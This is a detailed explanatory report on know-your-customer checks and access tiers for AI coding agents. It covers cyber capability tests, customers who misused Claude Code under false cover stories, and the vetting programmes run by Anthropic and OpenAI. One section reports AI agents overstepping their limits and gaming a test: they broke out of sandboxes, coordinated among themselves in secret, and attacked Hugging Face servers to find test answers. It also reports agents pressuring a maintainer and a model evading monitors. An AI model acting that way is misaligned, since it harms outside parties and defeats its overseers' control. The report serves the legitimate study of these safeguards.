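# Know-your-customer checks and access tiers for powerful coding agents

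## What are access tiers and know-your-customer checks for coding agents?

Access tiers and know-your-customer (KYC) checks are conditions that AI companies attach to the use of their coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a software task, run commands, read the results and continue with little human direction. A tier sets how much of a model, or which of its abilities, an account can use. A KYC check, which governments first required of banks, establishes who a customer is, what they are likely to do, and whether their conduct matches that expectation. Both are gates, meaning conditions a user must meet before using a model or some of its abilities.

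Two American companies, Anthropic (the Claude models and the agent Claude Code) and OpenAI (the GPT models and the agent Codex), restrict access in this way. For coding agents, the main reason is computer security. An agent that can repair a large program can often also find its vulnerabilities (security flaws) and write exploits (code that uses those flaws). People who defend networks and people who break into them both need that ability. Refusing all such work would turn away hospitals and banks that want to test their own systems, so the companies have chosen to sort users instead.

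### What a coding agent does in one task

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, a coding agent is a model inside a program, called a harness, that can act on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle behind OpenAI's agent. The user types an instruction. The harness adds descriptions of the available tools, the current folder and the rules on files and network access, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. One of the tools holds a written plan, which the model can update as it works. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the code that the agent has changed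 on the machine, and the final message only signals that the work is over.

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code gives the example of fixing failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It can use any command the user could type in the same terminal, so it can reach whatever the user's account and network can reach.

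The agent follows the same loop when a user asks it to find out whether an attacker could really use a suspected flaw in a login service, except that it is trying to get a script into the server instead of making a failing test pass. It reads the code or probes the running service, drafts a plan, writes a short script, runs it against the server, reads the error, corrects the script and tries again.

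Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, distinguish four things that news reports call "bugs": a candidate report, which describes a suspected flaw; an accepted vulnerability, which the software's maintainers have confirmed; an exploitable vulnerability, which has a credible path of attack; and an exploit chain, which combines several flaws to gain access. They argue that models have made candidate reports easy to produce, while maintainers' time to check and repair flaws remains scarce. Defenders therefore have good reason to ask for a working exploit, which helps maintainers decide which report to handle first and justifies the effort of fixing the flaw. An attacker wants the same script to break in. The two sessions could contain identical commands until the exploit works, after which the defender writes a patch and the attacker looks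 for data.

A dual-use request is one that a defender and an attacker could word in the same way. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual use, including exploit development, penetration testing (an agreed attack on a client's systems) and gaining higher privileges once inside a system; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign uses, such as secure coding and installing patches. The boundaries are rough, and Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, such as techniques for evading detection. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says the difference between good and bad use lies in the context rather than the request: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It planned to block these requests on Fable 5 until it had better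 ways to limit them to users it knew to be trustworthy.

### The layers between a user and a harmful result

The account check is the first of several safeguards to apply. It determines which models an account can use and, in some cases, how strict the later safeguards are for that account. The next is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This training relies only on what is in the conversation, so a false but plausible story can defeat it, as can a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting that gets around the safeguards.

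The safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers and can block, reroute or flag them. Its strictness is adjustable. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it widened this margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models. The margin inconveniences honest users. Anthropic says it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use prompts, though it does not consider that category highly concerning.

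Monitoring examines stored traffic afterwards. In May 2025, Anthropic was already combining real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that looked for jailbreaks that had got through. This layer depends on the company storing prompts and answers, so there is much less to search when a customer has zero data retention. The last layer is the ban, and its effectiveness depends on how well the company can recognise the same person when they return under a new name.

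These layers interact, because a company can loosen the classifiers for users it has vetted. Anthropic did so in 2025 for some users after manually reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, OpenAI tested how often versions of one model responded to requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains. The standard version responded to 1.5% of requests, the version for the lower tier of vetted users to 2%, and the version for the upper tier to 95%. The figures don't measure how good the answers were or what anyone did with them. Passing a check can therefore greatly change how often a model responds to such requests, but it may change very little if the tier it unlocks is only slightly less restricted.

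### Know your customer, from the bank to the AI account

US banking rules are a useful model because they spell out what "knowing" a customer involves. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, lists four requirements in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. A bank must verify the identity of its customers, verify the identity of the people who own and control a corporate customer, understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it for suspicious transactions.

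Identification is the most familiar part. The bank collects a customer's name, date of birth, address and government-issued ID number, and checks them against a passport, driver's licence or other records. For a company, it must also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds 25% or more and one person who runs the business. The aim, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), is to identify the real owners and not "straw men".

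The AI counterpart looks much the same to the customer. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a person provides a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and an organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic is stricter than the banking rule about photocopies, which it rejects and FinCEN lets banks accept for beneficial owners. But its check on organisations looks less thorough, because the list of what they should have ready doesn't include any information about their owners.

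In due diligence, the bank asks what the account is for and builds a risk profile from the answer. FinCEN wants the bank to be able to judge later activity against this profile, which might include the expected number of deposits in a month. The bank does not need to document the purpose further when it is obvious, as with a safe deposit box. The purpose of most coding accounts is similarly obvious, since a person who pays for a coding agent presumably wants to write code. However, AI companies do ask about purpose when the customer wants to do security work. OpenAI, for example, may ask applicants to Daybreak, its security programme, about their organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do.

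Enhanced due diligence takes the same inquiry further for customers who pose more risk. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, suggests that banks ask such customers about the source of their wealth, their financial statements and their major customers and suppliers, and review these customers more often. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks organisations that want to use the model for offensive testing for professional evidence rather than a statement of wealth, such as testers' certifications or a redacted test report.

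KYC also includes continuing monitoring. A bank may review a customer again after an unexplained change in account activity, a new owner, a subpoena or bad press. An AI company can watch for similar changes in the requests an account sends to the model, and if it retains those requests, it can read them, which gives it a richer record than a bank has. But customers adapt to monitoring. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their deposits to stay below the threshold. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime in itself under US law. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed KYC for companies that rent out computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, and expected customers to split large projects in the same way. Users of a coding agent can likewise split up the steps of an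 attack.

The comparison with banks is also limited because the law requires banks to identify customers and report suspicions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI write the terms of their own programmes. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

### The three instruments

AI companies have borrowed these parts of KYC unevenly, and one of their main instruments, the usage tier, borrows almost none of them.

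| Instrument | What the user provides | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | A photo ID and selfie, or an organisation's registration details | That a real person or registered organisation stands behind the account |
| Usage tier | Spending, account age, payment history | That the account pays and has lasted; nothing about who uses it |
| Trusted-access programme | Identity details, a description of the work, sometimes professional evidence, and promises about use | What the user does, what they say they want the model for, and later whether their requests fit |

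A usage tier is a level of volume or model access that an account can reach without proof of the user's identity. Companies can use usage tiers to limit unpaid bills and sudden surges in demand, and the tiers slow down abusers who have to start again with a new account. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users abilities, or weaker safeguards, that other users do not get. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, mentions "adjusted safeguards" for certain dual-use work. Identity verification is usually one step in such a programme, though a company can also require it on its own. OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. It writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it expects identification and questions about professional use to reduce misuse in combination with its other safeguards, but not to stop all of it.

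### Identity, intent and authorisation

An access check can cover who the user is, what they intend, and whether they have permission to test the system in question. These are easy to confuse because an honest professional with a signed contract passes all three. Suppose a woman who signs up as a security tester at a freight company asks a coding agent to validate an exploit on a server she describes as the company's own.

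A user shows her passport to the camera and gives her company's registration number, and both are genuine. The AI company can now ban her by name, and the police can identify her if something goes wrong. That may well deter her from misuse. But her passport can't reveal whether she plans to rob her employer or whether she has permission to work on a particular server.

The AI company's evidence of her intent is her own description of her work. Egan and Heim found the same difficulty with rented computing power, because a provider can collect statements of planned use but often cannot verify them. It is also not hard to write a convincing false statement. Fortune (2025) reported that a group, which Anthropic identified with high confidence as sponsored by the Chinese state, posed as a legitimate cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. The group divided its attacks into small, innocent-looking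 tasks and manipulated Claude Code into attempting to infiltrate about 30 organisations. Conduct over several weeks is better evidence of intent than any application form. A tester who validates an exploit and then asks for a patch looks different from one who then copies the customer database. However, some of the data may already be gone by the time the second pattern is clear.

A tester needs authorisation from the owner of the server. OpenAI's abuse policy covers this separately from intent, forbidding dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. So the freight company's tester, though correctly identified and well-meaning, still breaks the rule if the server turns out to belong to a payroll supplier. She also breaks it if her permission covered only a test copy and the agent moves on to the live system, which can easily happen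 because the agent chooses its own commands and may run hundreds of them in one turn.

The AI company can't easily check any of this. An address in a command does not reveal who owns the machine, and any permission is in a contract or email that the company has probably never seen. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, staff who test their employer's systems by attacking them, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team makes this promise when it applies, and Anthropic has to trust it for every later target. Even a signed permission for this exact server would not establish the tester's intent, because someone authorized to build the exploit can still keep a copy and sell it.

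## What harm are the gates meant to prevent?

Breaking into a computer network used to take rare skill, but coding agents can now supply much of that skill to anyone with an account. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model much better at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits than the models it sold to the public, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend or maintain important software. Anthropic reported that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run commands on a machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Such a model mostly makes expert attackers faster, but it gives novices, who far outnumber experts, an ability they didn't have before.

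### What the tests of closed models found

A company that describes its own model as too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so outside tests matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran some of the first. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise. One is capture-the-flag, in which the model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

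Each of those exercises tests one skill, but a real attack on a company links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network with a 32-step path from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Results were still improving at the cap, so an attacker who spent more money would probably succeed more often.

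But the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. No staff or software defended it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms and started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That limits what the test shows, though the systems of a small clinic or a town council may well be closer to the weakly defended kind.

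ExploitBench is a harder test of writing exploits. It gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports scores from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. These scores give credit for partial progress, which is of limited use to an attacker. The gap was much wider at the final stage, running any command on the target. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in a version of the test with occasional human hints, Mythos Preview reached that stage on 21 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two.

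On the simulated network, however, Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32 steps in 2 of 10 runs, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI points out that scores were near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare the two models, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at exploits. Anthropic's restrictions kept an unusual exploit-writing ability out of general circulation for a while, but they could not prevent network attacks using a rival's model unless the rival also restricted it.

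By July 2026, the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in tests that CAISI and AISI ran with the models' safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI reported that the models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps on the simulated network.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, then scored 100% on ExploitBench. Answers to a public test can leak into a model's training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra took full control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's strongest model that month was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said matched or exceeded the earlier Mythos 5 across its internal cyber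 tests.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on current, off-the-shelf software and devices, with no planted flaws and no known way to break in. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the most difficult group. Irregular judged that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets (those with all their defences in place). For example, it exploited a flaw in a common browser, but the browser's sandbox, which separates a web page from the rest of the computer, was turned off.

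OpenAI reports a stronger result from its own expert-led assessment, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can fail on one hardened target and succeed on another, and OpenAI does not describe how much the experts steered the work. But they leave some doubt about what Astra can do to a hardened target when its user is not an expert.

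### How quickly the ability is growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's capability by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow to almost 3 times its starting value at the first rate and almost 6 times at the second.

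Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change, partly because its exercises had become too short. Only six take an expert 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a strict limit on tokens. For most of the exercises, AISI also relied on expert estimates of how long they take rather than timed attempts. Still, the pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second network exercise that no model had finished before. So the ability can jump between versions of one model, without a new release to prompt a review of who has access.

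AISI also compared its estimate with results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. METR's results imply that this length doubles every 4.2 months for ordinary software engineering, close to the rate for hacking. This fits Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5, which it did not specifically train for cyber tasks. Anthropic thinks the model's skill at them probably reflects general improvement. If that is right, a company can't leave hacking out of a good coding agent, because hacking and fixing bugs both involve reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about where it fails and testing that theory. The company can still train the model to refuse, filter requests, or choose who can use the model.

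### The thresholds that trigger restrictions

OpenAI decides when to add safeguards by comparing each model with written capability levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI fears | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Many more attacks of the kinds that already exist | Put strong safeguards in place before outside release, and others before large-scale internal use |
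| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, such as an attack on military or industrial systems | Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary extortion and data theft fall far below that threshold, although OpenAI says its safeguards also cover lesser harms. The levels describe what a model could help someone do, not how many people are likely to try. OpenAI uses them to decide when to add protection, but they don't determine whether it should be an identity check, a stricter classifier or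 something else.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient.

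Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Under the Critical rating, OpenAI held back the most advanced security work, which it opened first to a small group of testers and planned to extend through the upper tier of its vetted programme. Ordinary customers still got the model, but in a version that refused more. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own training.

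OpenAI wrote the levels, tested the model and decided that its safeguards were good enough. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Anthropic also judged its own models. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5, it wrote that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", and presented the limited release of Mythos Preview in April as a response to those risks.

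### Customers who misused coding agents

The recorded cases of misuse fall short of the Critical level, and the best known ones came before Mythos Preview. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The agent helped break into the networks and read the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The criminal had claimed, in the agent's standing instructions, to be testing networks under official support contracts.

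A passport check would not have exposed that lie about permission, but a request to see the contracts might have. An identity check could still have helped, because someone running an extortion business has good reason not to give their real name to a company that keeps records of the work. They might have gone elsewhere or had to find a false identity first.

The same report described a seller of ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. The seller offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 and, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have built its main parts without Claude. Identity checks probably have the best chance of stopping people like this, who have little skill of their own and would lose the most from a permanent ban.

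The gates are much less likely to stop the North Korean workers in the report, who posed as ordinary software engineers to get remote jobs at large US companies and used Claude to do the work. Their false identities had already satisfied employers, who usually vet new hires more closely than software companies vet subscribers. Most of their requests were for normal programming, so a classifier for attacks would have had little to detect. The harm was the fraud itself and the wages, which went to a government under sanctions.

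Anthropic's November 2025 report described the Chinese state-linked group that had posed as a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points for each target. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by reporting login details that did not work. A state can register a real company and supply real employees with real passports, so an identity check would have delayed this group and cost it some money but probably not stopped it. Anthropic would have learned more by asking the supposed firm's clients whether they had hired it.

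Anthropic found and chose to publish these cases, so they can't show how common misuse is, and they leave out anyone who avoided detection. In the three that involved hacking or fraud under a cover story, the extortionist lied about a contract, the workers about who they were, and the state group about its employer and its purpose.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. Gates on customers address only the first, and the most serious public incident of 2026 was an example of the second.

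In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its own models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous work in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied their sandboxes with software. They also used this service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Agents stuck on an exercise began to look for the answers on other companies' systems.

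One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents found login credentials that users had left exposed, combined them with further unknown flaws, and ran commands on dozens of the company's servers. They were looking for test answers. The exercises they discussed in their messages came mostly (93%) from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they continued because they had read online that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

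The intrusion looked like a crime to Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and referred to an attacker. The company had gone through more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the attacker's model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It had connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after a security alert the day before, though one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet as early as late May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI, also describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves.

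No identity check could have prevented this, because there was no customer. The people who started the test worked for OpenAI, and they had not told the agents to attack anyone outside the company. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the activity as clearly unethical.

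AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case later that month. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents did not have to break out to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately allowed access.

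AISI is a government body that tests models and would pass almost any check, which is why it had the models without their classifiers. But a safeguard that a company removes to help an honest user might also have stopped the agent from misbehaving. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found in a repeat of the exercise that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. A vetted tester who gets a less restricted agent may therefore need closer monitoring than an ordinary customer, however good her credentials are.

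For Astra, OpenAI separated the two kinds of protection. It can relax the limits on security work for vetted users, but whenever anyone outside the company uses Astra with tools, it monitors for signs of unauthorised action and can stop a task while it runs. In a test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. It is less certain that the monitoring will work, because it depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task.

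## How do the labs' trusted-access programmes work?

OpenAI and Anthropic let vetted users do security work that their models otherwise refuse, and sort those users into tiers. An individual with a government photo ID and a paid account can apply for the lowest tier. The higher tiers are only for organisations, and Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest tier together with the US government. The schemes are less than a year old, and the companies have already rewritten the rules several times.

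### From chosen partners to application forms

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published in April, names the first organisations to sign up. Most were large financial companies, such as JPMorgan Chase, or security firms, such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to CAISI and AISI so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

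Anthropic was more selective with Mythos Preview. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that members including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco would use the model to look for flaws in their own products. About 50 partners had access at first, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Anthropic admitted then that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities. Choosing the users was a substitute for those safeguards. It also gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

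Other security teams could apply to the first version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which was free and had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* says the program covers only the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at hacking than Mythos. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant in September, says Claude will no longer block dual-use security work by default on the approved account. Its examples are basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find in its products.

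By June, both companies were moving towards what Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called "selective access", in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. In August, OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification programme into one three-tier scheme. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members will move into the highest tier. In November, OpenAI announced a stronger security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and members of Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it.

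### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the conservative safeguards on the company's ordinary models block most cyber work. Anyone can still use those models to review code or patch known flaws. Users who want to do more must apply for one of three tiers. All three include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for security work, but they differ in how much of that work the safeguards allow.

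| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
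| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | Also a record of offensive security work | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Data retention | Required by default | Required by default | Required by default |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

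An independent researcher can therefore use a successor to the model that only about 50 partners had in April, though with more of its abilities blocked. Anthropic also recommends Defense Access to most companies that run critical infrastructure. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and any request with stated malicious intent.

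For Defense Access, Anthropic checks who applicants are but relies mostly on their own account of what they do. Red Team applicants need a record that others can confirm. A testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An in-house team has to name its leader, give its approximate size, and prove that its employer has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. Anthropic prefers proof that it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The Chinese state-linked group that posed as a security firm in 2025 could not have met this standard with a cover story alone, though a state could probably still obtain a CVE credit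 or hire certified testers.

Anthropic also sets security requirements for applicants, because someone who steals a verified account avoids the identity check. Defense applicants must declare that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use an account, and it works for anyone who copies it. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team applicants must already have phishing-resistant authentication, and must declare that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and do background checks.

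Most of these declarations are promises, but Anthropic enforces a few of its rules through software. In the Console, its site for developers, an administrator has to assign the programme to a workspace, which stays inactive until its settings comply. If a company exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count towards the total, and a company can add only people from the team named in its application.

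### The US government's part in Specialized Access

Specialized Access is for teams that have permission to attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to transfer money. An organisation has to show that it is authorised to test these systems, not just that it runs one, and explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Its rules don't specify which agency is involved or whether the government can veto an applicant. Former Glasswing members don't need a new approval for the current models.

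The US government had already influenced who could use Mythos. After export controls led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June, the company restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Joint review lets Anthropic draw on people who may know more than it does about hostile states and front companies, but it also gives one government influence over which foreign banks and power companies can test their systems with the model. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

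An honest applicant can fail for reasons it can't easily change. To decide whether an organisation is eligible, Anthropic considers the laws where it operates, the risk of diversion (approved users passing access to others), and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A refused applicant can still use the ordinary models and apply again after seven days.

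### Monitoring after approval

Anthropic stores prompts to Mythos models and their answers for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and the programme normally requires that people can review those flags. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support human review, so on Bedrock Anthropic admits only organisations that have an exemption from data retention.

These exemptions leave a gap, because an exempt organisation can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which the customer would store the prompts and answers on its own infrastructure and Anthropic would run automated monitoring on them there.

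### How OpenAI admits people and companies

Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue. Red is for organisations, although OpenAI says it may make exceptions for some individuals. Individual applicants must be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Before the identity check can begin, they need a paid plan and Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential nobody can copy off it. OpenAI does not accept a credential on a phone or in a password manager as a substitute.

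The identity check runs through the verification company Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It covers a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. The hardware key then protects the verified account from theft. It also makes the account harder to sell, because the buyer needs the key to sign in, but the owner could still lend out the key or sign in for someone else.

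In August, OpenAI announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that all individual accounts would need a key from 1 September. However, its help page gives existing users until 1 October. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may have decided to allow an extra month.

Individuals can lose Blue without doing anything malicious. If they turn off Advanced Account Security or remove their only qualifying key, they may have to verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee they will regain access. Its support staff can't override a verification decision. OpenAI has also removed access from some individual accounts after correcting a technical fault in its own verification process, and told their owners to reapply. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

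An organisation applies to OpenAI once for both Codex and the API, and one of its administrators must submit the form. OpenAI asks about the organisation's security work and checks the applicant's ID and basic company details. It describes its criteria only in general terms, such as risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so a small firm can't tell in advance what proof would be enough, though it can with Anthropic.

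Under the terms that OpenAI attaches to the form, a false answer is a material breach, and the customer is responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and keys. The customer may not share or sell access without written consent. If a third party makes a claim over use that breaches the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Governments have a separate track, which covers only defensive work for an approved government purpose.

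### Switches and models in Daybreak

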